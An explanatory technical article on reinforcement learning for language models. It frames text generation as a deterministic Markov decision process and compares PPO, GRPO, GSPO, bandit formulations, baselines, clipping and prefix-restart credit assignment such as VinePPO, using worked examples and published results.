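# Text generation as a deterministic Markov decision process: what changes for reinforcement learning

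## Text generation written as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making better-scoring behaviour more likely. It developed around games, robots and control problems. Developers now also use it on language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its first large-scale use on these models to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences between answers. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that a simpler signal, whether the final answer was correct, could substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

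Most work on reinforcement learning for text generation borrows its mathematics from earlier reinforcement learning, in particular the Markov decision process (MDP). Text generation is an unusual MDP because its environment is deterministic. When a model picks a token, the token is added to the text and nothing else happens, whereas a robot's wheel can slip and a card player can draw a bad card. Determinism simplifies much of the theory, but some results attributed to it depend on other convenient features of text, so it helps to define the terms before using them.

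### The ordinary definitions

A Markov decision process (MDP) has an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which those choices act on. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a general loop in which the agent acts, receives an observation and updates its picture of the world; an MDP is the simpler case where the observation reveals the full state. At each step the process is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. A transition rule P(s' | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s', and a reward function r(s, a) returns a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The horizon is the maximum number of steps in an episode.

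The policy, π(a | s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode. Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which keeps the sum finite when an episode may never end. Generated text has a length limit, so practitioners commonly set the factor to 1, and the formulas here omit it.

Three more quantities do most of the work:

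- The value V(s) is the expected sum of rewards from state s onward, if the agent follows its current policy.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average choice in that state.

All of these values depend on both the state and the policy, so they change when the policy changes, even if the environment stays the same.

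### The same definitions for text

For a language model the state is the prefix: the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token. The transition is

s' = s followed by a

with probability 1. The policy is the model itself. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a language model already outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so nobody has to build a separate policy network. The vocabulary typically holds 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is a lot of actions by the standards of games. Even at the low end there are about a billion possible two-token responses.

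An episode ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) represents this ending as a move to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and where the reward is zero. Usually, the reward is zero at every token except the last, where the finished response receives a single score R, called the outcome reward. A complete sampled response is called a rollout, and the whole construction is called the token-level MDP.

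Determinism already shortens one formula. In an ordinary MDP the Q-value averages over all the states that might come next. Here only one can, so

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s'), and A(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s),

where a finished response has no value left to collect. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this form of the advantage and note that it depends on the environment being deterministic. With random transitions, the right-hand side for one observed next state would be only a noisy sample of the advantage.

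### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is *a* and *b*, and every response has two tokens. A response scores 1 if it ends in *a* and 0 if it ends in *b*. The model's first token is *a* with probability 0.5. Its second token is *a* with probability 0.8 if the first was *a*, and 0.2 if the first was *b*.

The values follow by working backwards. From the prefix a, the model finishes with a (and scores 1) with probability 0.8, so the value is 0.8. From the prefix b the value is 0.2. The prompt's value is the average over the first token, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Subtracting gives all six advantages:

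| Prefix | Value of prefix | Next token | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | 0.5 | a | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| prompt | 0.5 | b | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| a | 0.8 | a | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| a | 0.8 | b | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| b | 0.2 | a | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| b | 0.2 | b | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

The score depends only on the second token, but the first token still has an advantage of +0.3 or −0.3 because this particular model tends to follow an opening a with another a. If training made the model always finish with a, every prefix would have value 1 and the choice of first token would stop mattering. Within each prefix, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the model's probabilities (for instance, 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0), because they measure distance from the average.

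### Five properties that usually arrive together

A single written answer with an outcome reward has five properties that make life easier:

- Deterministic transitions: the state and the action fix the next state.
- Known transitions: the learner can work out what comes next, or the odds of it, without trying the action.
- A tree of states: exactly one sequence of actions leads from the start to each state, so different histories never merge.
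- Free resets: the trainer can restart from any state at will.
- Reward only at the end.

None of them guarantees the rest. Backgammon has known transitions and random ones, since everybody knows the odds of the dice. Other environments split the list differently:

| Environment | Deterministic | Known to the learner | Tree | Free resets | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One written answer, outcome reward | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
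| Chess against a fixed program | under conditions | only with a copy of the program | no | yes | yes |
| Simulated robot | yes | only by running the simulator | no | yes | usually not |
| Queries to a live database | mostly | no | no | no | depends on the task |

The chess entry assumes that the opponent always gives the same reply in the same position. In *Stockfish randomicity*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, syzygy (2023) explains that a search on a single processor thread is deterministic, but that changing the size of the program's memory table changes its moves. A program that plays against the clock may also search a little deeper on one run than on the next. So a "fixed" opponent needs fixed settings and a fixed search depth as well as fixed code. Even then, the states don't form a tree, because two different move orders can reach the same position.

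The robot can be simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine whose simulations are deterministic and whose state is easy to set and reset, according to the *Simulation* page of its official documentation. Repeating a run exactly from a mid-run state also requires restoring the solver's starting guess, since many physical systems amplify tiny numerical differences exponentially. Rewards in such tasks usually arrive throughout the episode, for distance covered or energy saved, because of how the task was designed and not because of the physics.

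Databases show most clearly that a deterministic environment can still be unknown to the agent. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark where an AI agent handles customer requests, an ordinary Python function computes every change to the database, so the same call on the same contents always has the same effect. The agent still can't predict what a lookup will return, which is why it needs the lookup. Some databases are not fully deterministic. DuckDB, for example, may return the same rows in a different order when a query is repeated, especially when several threads share the work. A test copy of a database is also easy to restore, but restoring a live one would not reverse a refund already sent to a customer.

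The tree property comes from the choice to keep the whole history in the state, not from determinism. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) lists as a separate structural assumption that each state contains the complete record of the actions that produced it. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) illustrates the effect of this choice with a deterministic combination lock of ten positions, where the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small network given only the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while a similar network given the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

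Yuan and Xie then tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-4B, with logic puzzles. Training on the full action history gave 2.5% accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 0.2% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. Training on a compact description of the current board gave 76.1% and 75.0%. On Sudoku the gap was small, 92.3% against 97.1%. These effects are large, but the compact version also used a separately trained model to estimate the next board, and an essay has no obvious equivalent of a board to describe. Yuan and Xie reserve "Markov state" for the compact description, but a prefix is also a Markov state in the formal sense. Because a prefix never recurs within a problem, nothing learned at one prefix transfers to another unless the network generalises.

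Resetting to a prefix is easy in text generation because a prefix is a string. Kazemnejad and colleagues repeatedly feed a half-finished answer back to the model and let it continue. They contrast this with Gym, a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, which only allows a restart from the beginning. Averaging the scores of several such continuations estimates the value of the prefix. In the two-token example, sixteen continuations from the prefix a would give an estimate with mean 0.8 and standard error 0.1. *TPPO* (2026) uses this kind of sampled average as a reference for the values that a trained network predicts. The method in *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) returns to selected prefixes during training and samples new endings, so many responses share a beginning.

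Determinism offers a slow substitute for resets, because an agent can return to an earlier state by starting over and repeating the same actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes agents that exploited this repeatability in Atari games, reaching state-of-the-art scores by memorising a good sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. As a remedy, it proposes "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one, which makes a memorised sequence unreliable.

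Reward only at the end is the easiest of the five to lose, and many training setups lose it while keeping the transitions deterministic. They often add a penalty that keeps the model close to a fixed earlier version of itself, the reference model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version, in which every token carries its own small penalty and the last token also carries the outcome reward. This spreads the rewards over the response.

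### Where the randomness remains

Yang and colleagues write that all the randomness in the text MDP resides in the policy, which is true between the first token and the last. A training run has other sources of randomness, the first of which is the prompt. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the distribution of user prompts as the MDP's starting distribution, which is enormous because it includes any conceivable prompt. Two batches of prompts can differ in difficulty by chance.

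Randomness also comes from sampling the model's tokens. In the two-token example, this is the only source of randomness, yet responses to the same prompt score 1 half the time and 0 half the time. Fixing a prefix reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because the remaining tokens are still sampled. Rewards would be predictable only if the policy were deterministic as well as the environment. The grader may sometimes add noise by scoring the same response differently on different occasions, and when tools or other speakers insert text, the next state depends on that text as well as on the model's token.

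### The policy gradient, PPO and GRPO

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some version of the policy gradient, which adjusts the model's weights θ in the direction that raises the expected reward J. The probability of a rollout is a product:

p(rollout) = P(prompt) × ∏ π(a | s) × ∏ P(s' | s, a)

J is the sum of p × R over all rollouts. Because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of J becomes an average that sampling can estimate:

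∇J = E[ R × ∇ log p(rollout) ] = E[ R × ∑ ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the prompt and transition terms drop out because they do not contain θ. This works even when transitions are random, as with dice rolls in backgammon, provided they don't depend on the weights. Shen and colleagues, who give the full derivation, tie the cancellation to deterministic transitions when they summarize the case of text, but their algebra doesn't require determinism.

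Using the raw reward R gives a noisy gradient estimate. The usual remedy is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from R. Han and Hu go through the proof that a baseline chosen independently of the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged. This holds because probabilities always sum to 1, and the average of ∇ log π is therefore the gradient of a constant, which is zero. By the same argument, a different number can be subtracted at each prefix, such as the prefix's value, which leads to weighting each token by its advantage.

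The two-token example shows what this buys. Let p be the probability that the model starts with a. Then J = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), and its slope is 0.6. At p = 0.5 the derivative of the log-probability is +2 when the model starts with a and −2 when it starts with b. Multiplying by the raw score gives 2 for aa, −2 for ba and 0 for the other two responses, which averages to 0.6 with a variance of 1.64. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 keeps the average and cuts the variance to 0.64. Using the exact advantage of the first token gives 0.6 every time. (The perfect score is partly an accident of the even split between a and b. With an uneven split some variance would remain.)

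Exact advantages are not available for a real model, and the two best-known algorithms differ mainly in what they use instead. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each prefix, and uses those estimates to compute a separate advantage for each token. It reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates and clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability so that moving the ratio far from 1 does not improve the objective further.

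Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and GRPO keeps PPO's clipping.

Yang and colleagues find that critic-free methods of this kind dominate current practice, although some researchers argue that a critic is worth using on long tasks.

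## Choosing the unit of action: the whole response or each token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which raises the question of why tokens should count as separate actions. The alternative is to treat the whole response as one action. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) defines both versions. In the token-level MDP, the state grows with every token. In the other version, the state is the prompt alone and the episode ends after one step. This version is called a response-level bandit because a bandit is a one-step decision process.

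This bandit has one arm for each possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that is more than 10^450 arms. The number hardly matters in practice, because the model still builds its response token by token and the gradient is the same as when each token is treated as an action.

### Why the two gradients are identical

Write x for the prompt and y for the response. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

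log π(y | x) = ∑ log π(a | s)

Now take the gradient of both sides and multiply by R − b, where R is the outcome reward and b is a baseline that depends only on the prompt:

(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∑ (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

The left side is the update for the bandit, and the right side is the update for the token-level MDP when every token carries the weight R − b. They are equal for each response, not just on average. In the two-token example, the response aa has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The update is the same whether the training code applies that weight to log 0.4 or to log 0.5 and log 0.8 separately.

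The choice of unit therefore has no effect until some other part of the algorithm treats the tokens of one response differently.

### What determinism contributes

The right-hand side above would also be valid for a game with random transitions, such as backgammon, because transition probabilities drop out of the policy gradient there too. Deterministic transitions therefore don't explain this simplicity, though people often credit them for it.

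What determinism does provide is the right to call the whole response an action. Suppose the model writes one token, the environment then flips a coin and shows the result, and the model scores 1 if its second token matches the coin. A model that reads the coin can score 1 every time. A model that has to commit to both tokens before the flip scores 1 only half the time. The policy gradient works perfectly well in this game, but the game is not a bandit over two-token responses. In ordinary text generation nothing arrives halfway through, so committing in advance costs nothing. (When a conversation has several turns, *SeeUPO* (2026) treats each turn as one action, which leads back to an ordinary MDP.)

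Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, made an influential case for the bandit view. The standard method for training on human preferences was then PPO, which could require four models in memory at once. They argued that the MDP reduces to a prompt and a terminal state, because the transitions are deterministic and only a finished response gets a real score. They compared REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with one running-average baseline, against a per-token version with a learned baseline for each prefix. On a summarization dataset, the win rates as judged by GPT-4 were 70.7% for REINFORCE, 70.4% for the per-token version and 67.6% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset with Llama-7B, they were 55.3%, 52.3% and 32.0%, respectively.

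They concluded that modelling partial responses is unnecessary. But the two gradients agree on average, so the comparison tests the learned baseline, which evidently didn't help on short answers from well-pretrained models. The PPO run on dialogue also seems to have gone wrong, since its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE.

### Baselines, bootstrapping and discounting

A bandit has one state per prompt, so it allows only one baseline per prompt, while the token-level MDP allows a different baseline at every prefix. The choice of baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it can change the noise a lot, as it did in the two-token example.

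Han and Hu show that, among baselines that depend only on the prompt, the one that gives the lowest variance is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient. Longer responses have larger gradients, and length tends to correlate with reward, so this weighted average may be far from the plain mean. Using a group's mean reward as the baseline breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled response, because the response's own reward is part of the mean. Han and Hu also show that, without division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the average gradient by a factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, which the learning rate can absorb. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids the shrinkage by leaving the response's own reward out of the mean.

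Bootstrapping means using the critic's estimate for a later prefix in place of the final score. The bandit formulation has no later prefix, so it can't bootstrap. At the extreme, a token's credit is V(s') − V(s), the critic's value after the token minus its value before, and if the critic is wrong, the average gradient is wrong too. PPO usually blends this estimate with the real score using a parameter λ. Shen and colleagues show that setting λ = 1 gives the actual return minus the critic's value for the current prefix. A bad critic then adds noise but no bias, so the average gradient is the same as in the bandit formulation. Ahmadian and colleagues found that λ = 1 gave the highest reward and that reward fell steadily as λ decreased.

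Discounting also makes the two formulations differ. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token response is credited with only about 0.00004 times the final score. The bandit formulation treats the whole response as one step and has nothing to discount, so the two match only when the factor is 1.

### When rewards arrive along the way

The equivalence also holds for some rewards earned within the response. He, Xia and colleagues (*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, 2025) assume that every token earns a true reward that nobody can measure, and that the response's score is the sum of those rewards (discounted, if there is a discount factor). Their "trajectory policy gradient theorem" shows that the score alone then gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.

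The proof reuses the baseline argument. The rewards for earlier tokens are already fixed when the model picks a new token, so adding them to that token's weight doesn't change the average gradient. Past and future rewards add up to the total score, so each token can be weighted by the total. Shen and colleagues give the textbook version, which starts from the total score and removes past rewards to reduce noise without changing the average gradient.

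The assumption that token rewards add up to the response's score is easy to meet by assigning the whole score to the last token. It becomes restrictive when we want particular token rewards. If a teacher would give credit for a sound intermediate step but the score checks only the final answer, the teacher's token rewards don't add up to the score, and training will optimize the score.

An unbiased estimate can also be noisy. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and each one independently raises or lowers the score by 1. For any given token, the signal is plus or minus 1, while the other 999 tokens contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 32. It takes roughly 1,000 responses to average that noise down to the size of the signal, so "all you need" is too strong. He and colleagues acknowledge the noise in their remarks, where they expect PPO, with a baseline at each prefix, to have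 smoother gradients than GRPO or RLOO, provided that its critic starts out well trained.

### Clipping per token or per response

PPO and GRPO reuse each batch for several updates. After the first update, the responses come from an older version of the model, so they are usually weighted by the ratio of their probability under the new model to their probability under the old one. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of the token ratios. Transition probabilities also cancel in this ratio, even in a random environment. Han and Hu show that weighting by the product gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Weighting each token by its own ratio gives the gradient of a surrogate objective, which corrects for the change in each token's probability but still uses prefixes sampled from the old model.

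The product of the token ratios is correct but very unstable. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Using each token's ratio separately avoids this, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that it works well enough while the models stay close. If each ratio is 1 + δ and the δs are small, the product is roughly 1 plus their sum, so the token-level gradient nearly matches the whole-response gradient. The approximation weakens as the samples get older, and when the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities.

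PPO and GRPO clip each token's ratio separately. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses instead. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argued that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. Their ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

ratio = (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1 / length)

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" clips the geometric mean of a response's token ratios at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. For GRPO, which clips each token's ratio separately, the paper uses 0.2 below and 0.27 above. Even within the narrower range, a whole response can change considerably in probability. If a response has 1,000 tokens, a geometric mean of 1.0004 means it has become about 1.5 times as likely.

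GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still reached better accuracy with the same computing power. The test used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. About 10% of the chosen parts changed after a single update, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed Routing Replay, a fix that reuses the earlier choices, and GSPO did not.

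Better importance sampling may not explain the gain. A geometric mean is not the true ratio, so GSPO gives up the unbiasedness that made the response-level product attractive. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment that removed GSPO's weights and kept its response-level clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so the gain probably came from the clipping.

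As *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, response-level clipping also discards every token in a response whose average ratio moves too far, including tokens whose own ratios hardly moved. And it can leave a response unclipped when large shifts at individual prefixes average out. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that works on segments of the response.

In December 2025, Zheng, Lin and colleagues, who had earlier proposed GSPO, reported more favorable results for token-level ratios. In their experiments, a plain policy gradient with token-level correction was the most stable method when each batch was used for one update. With several updates per batch, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that GRPO's token-level objective is ill-posed, and they suggest that the main problem is stale samples and changing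 routes.

Clipping in general has two further problems. PPO's rule doesn't cap large ratios when the advantage is negative, so a few bad responses can dominate an update. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model without a reference-model penalty, both GRPO and RLOO collapsed partway through. Capping those ratios at 3 kept GRPO stable. Clipping also means that a baseline is no longer guaranteed to leave the gradient unbiased, because the clipped gradients don't average to zero. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean corrects this with response-level ratios, but with token-level ratios a bias generally remains unless the trainer also subtracts the average weighted gradient at each prefix.

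### Is it just supervised fine-tuning?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni et al.) extends the bandit view. It identifies two assumptions in the usual setup: states are just lists of past actions, and every token receives an equal share of the credit. The paper argues that together these produce a "degenerate" MDP in which GRPO reduces to filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model answers a set of problems, a checker sorts the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely and, in the full version, the incorrect ones less likely.

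The derivation drops the reference-model penalty and assumes that no ratio reaches the clipping limits. The advantage is the same for every token in a response, so it can be moved outside the sum over tokens. When answers are scored 0 or 1, all correct answers to a problem share one positive weight and all incorrect answers share one negative weight. The result is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, as in supervised training.

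They tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table gives accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen-2.5:

| Training | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
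| Correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Incorrect answers only | 55.27 | 0 | 76.04 | 0 |
| Correct and incorrect | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Larger models gave similar results on GSM8K. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning on both kinds of answer reached 83.7%, GRPO 82.4% and PPO 81.9%. With Qwen3-8B, the same methods reached 91.5%, 92.1% and 91.8%. The DeepSeek model started at 0.07%, but a model built for mathematics can surely do grade-school problems, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to present answers in the format the checker accepted.

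A little algebra explains why the methods come out so close. Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular problem. Averaged over fresh samples, the log-probability gradients of the correct answers add up to ∇p. Those of the incorrect answers add up to −∇p, because the two chances sum to 1. Raising correct answers with weight u and lowering incorrect ones with weight v therefore gives

(u + v) ∇p

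on average, whatever the two weights are. Leaving aside GRPO's division by length, every trained row of the table without a penalty pushes in the same average direction on a given problem. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes u + v equal to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. So GRPO puts more emphasis on problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

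The equivalence also means that filtered fine-tuning on the model's own fresh answers is a policy gradient method. The answers must be fresh because the algebra holds only for samples from the current model. Training on a fixed collection of correct answers would stop helping once the model had learned to imitate them, whereas resampling turns each improvement into new training data. The appendix by Samineni and colleagues also keeps importance ratios, clipping and the removal of groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. An earlier abstract in the NeurIPS listing of their paper described the standard approach as "effectively equivalent to outcome-driven supervised learning". The later version more accurately calls it an on-policy variant of supervised fine-tuning.

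Negative examples have no counterpart in ordinary supervised fine-tuning either, and the evidence on their value is mixed. Adding them raised the larger model's Countdown accuracy from 53.57% to 65.89% but lowered the smaller model's from 44.01% to 37.86%. With two responses per prompt, Ahmadian and colleagues found an average win rate of 61.3% for RLOO and 56.1% for RAFT, which trains only on the best response in each group.

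A model trained only on negative examples scored zero on Countdown, even though the average update from such examples points in the correct direction. Making one wrong answer less likely makes every other answer more likely, and when the model rarely succeeds, most of those are wrong too. The updates probably average out to the correct direction only over far more samples than a batch contains. *Mirage or Method?* lists the success of negative-only training among several surprising claims whose limits were still unclear.

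Of the two assumptions, the derivation uses only the equal weights, not the fact that states are lists of past actions. Weighting every move in a backgammon game by whether the player won would also give filtered fine-tuning, on won and lost games. So "degenerate" fairly describes how GRPO assigns credit, but not the text MDP. In the two-token example, different prefixes have different values, and a method that estimates those values can use information that filtered fine-tuning ignores.

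### Why dividing by length favours long wrong answers

Samineni and colleagues also blame the setup for responses growing longer during training, which DeepSeek's researchers had presented as a sign of deeper reasoning. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. It therefore penalizes a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 by 0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000. It reinforces each token of a correct answer more strongly when the answer is short.

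On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, incorrect answers first got shorter and then much longer, both under GRPO and under fine-tuning on correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers lengthened only slightly. When training used only correct answers, lengths stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training on incorrect answers drives the growth, although a selection effect may also contribute. As the model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which may need longer attempts.

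Wrong answers are favored for being longer because of the division by length, not because of determinism or equal credit. By the chain rule, giving every token the full weight R − b produces the exact policy gradient. Dividing by length produces the gradient for a different reward, (R − b)/length, under which a longer wrong answer scores better. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the division. GSPO still has the factor of 1/length in its gradient because it uses a geometric mean, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a modified response-level method to correct this.

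## Assigning credit to tokens and steps

To give different tokens different weights, a trainer has to know how much each one contributed to the score. In most reinforcement learning problems, some of the score is due to chance. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who buy lottery tickets and pick their own numbers. Only one of them wins, but neither choice of numbers was better, so the winner's choice deserves no credit for the prize.

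Pan and Schölkopf separate skill from luck by treating the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player. Without discounting, their result is

total reward = V(start) + ∑ A(s, a) + ∑ B(s, a, s')

The advantages A measure what the agent's actions contributed. The luck term B measures what the environment's random response contributed:

B(s, a, s') = V(s') − (average value of the states that could have followed a)

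### Why the score splits exactly

When a model writes text, only one state can follow each token. The average in the definition of B is then just V(s'), so every luck term is zero and

R = V(prompt) + ∑ A(s, a)

The same result follows from the earlier formula for the advantage, V(s') − V(s), with R in place of V(s') at the last token. When we add these up, each value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves R − V(prompt). The two-token example confirms it:

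| Response | Value of prompt | First token | Second token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1 |
| ab | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| ba | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 1 |
| bb | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

We can read the value as a running estimate of the chance of success, and a token's credit is the change it makes to that chance.

Pan and Schölkopf point out that the deterministic identity holds for any trajectory, whichever policy produced it. We can therefore split the score of a human's solution using the current model's values, without probability ratios. They use this to learn advantages from old data, by fitting each total reward as a starting value plus a sum of advantages. In random environments, they also have to fit the luck terms, which takes a learned model of the transitions.

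Of the five properties of text generation, only determinism is needed to make the luck terms zero. They are also zero in chess against a program that always plays the same move in the same position, even though chess states don't form a tree. If individual tokens earn rewards, R is the sum of those rewards. A grader that can give the same response different scores would add one nonzero luck term, at the end.

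The variance of the score also splits across tokens. Each token's advantage averages zero given its prefix, so the cross terms cancel and the variance is the sum of the average squared advantages. In the example, the first token contributes 0.09 and the second 0.16, for a total of 0.25, the largest variance a 0-or-1 score can have. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the root-mean-square advantage can therefore be at most about 0.016, so a few tokens can have large advantages only if most have advantages close to zero.

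### What the split leaves open

The identity determines how the credits add up, but it doesn't give the values, so we still have to estimate them.

Credit also depends on how the current model would finish the response. Suppose a model can solve a problem by counting cases, which works 60% of the time, or by a substitution, which works 20% of the time. Starting the substitution has a negative advantage, even if a stronger model would do better with it than by counting cases. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, defines credit relative to the policy that writes the continuation, so two methods that use different policies to continue the response measure different quantities.

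A wrong step can also receive positive credit. Suppose a wrong step lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, and the model then corrects the mistake, which brings the chance back to 0.5. The wrong step gets −0.2 and the correction gets +0.2, which seems reasonable. But if an odd-looking result tends to make the model check its work, the wrong step might raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 and get +0.1. GRPO is much cruder, since it gives a positive weight to every wrong step in a response that ends correctly, whether or not the mistake helped.

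### Estimating credit by restarting from a prefix

Because a prefix is easy to restore, a trainer can estimate the credit of a step directly:

1. Stop the response just before the step and feed the prefix back to the model.
2. Sample K continuations, grade them and average the scores.
3. Do the same from the prefix that ends just after the step.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

If each continuation scores 0 or 1 and the true value is v, the average over K continuations has a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/K). With v = 0.5 and K = 10, this is 0.16. The credit is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is about 0.22. Halving that error takes four times as many continuations.

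These errors are large compared with the advantages of single tokens. We would need about 2,000 continuations from each prefix to reduce the error of a difference to 0.016 when values are near 0.5. This is a good reason to estimate credit for whole steps, such as a sentence or a line of algebra, and give every token in a step the same credit.

Neighbouring steps also share an error, because the estimate at the prefix between them is added to the earlier step's credit and subtracted from the later one's. If that estimate is too low, the earlier step gets a penalty and the later one gets a matching bonus. Kazemnejad and colleagues give a possible example, in which a model was writing (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. Rewriting the 2 as 14/7 received −0.3 and adding the numerators received +0.4, although both steps were correct and routine. Kazemnejad and colleagues interpret these values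 as real changes in the chance of success, but some swings of this size are bound to be noise when K is small.

The method requires a lot of computation. For a 1,000-token response split into ten equal steps, with K = 10, the continuations total about 55,000 tokens, or 55 times the length of the response. Restarting at every token would take about 5 million. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation as roughly quadratic in response length, which is right if longer responses have proportionally more steps.

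Feeding a prefix back in restores the exact text but may not restore the model's exact internal numbers, because rounding depends on how the software batches and divides the work. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K problems. It picked tokens where the model's top two choices were close, swapped in the alternative, and compared the success rates of the continuations. It did this twice from the saved internal state and once by feeding in the text again, with the same random seeds each time.

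In the main test, with four continuations for each choice, the two runs from the saved state disagreed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero at 15.1% of the relevant tokens. Feeding in the text raised the disagreement to 33.8%. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and credit switched between positive and negative at only 3.9% of the relevant tokens. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero, so averaged gradients should be largely safe. Methods that use a threshold to pick out a few "critical" tokens are less safe, since they would pick noticeably different ones. Matteson also found that arithmetic routines whose rounding doesn't depend on batching removed every difference. The noise came from computing the model's probabilities, not from the text environment, which is deterministic.

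### VinePPO: restarts in place of a critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues brought restarts to PPO training of language models in 2024 and published a fuller version of the work in 2025. The idea goes back to a 2015 variant of Trust Region Policy Optimization, a forerunner of PPO. That variant had limited use because few environments allowed resets.

VinePPO replaces PPO's trained critic with value estimates from sampled continuations and keeps the rest of PPO. It cuts a solution into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, samples nine continuations from each boundary, and gives all the tokens in a step the same advantage. The model never trains on the continuations.

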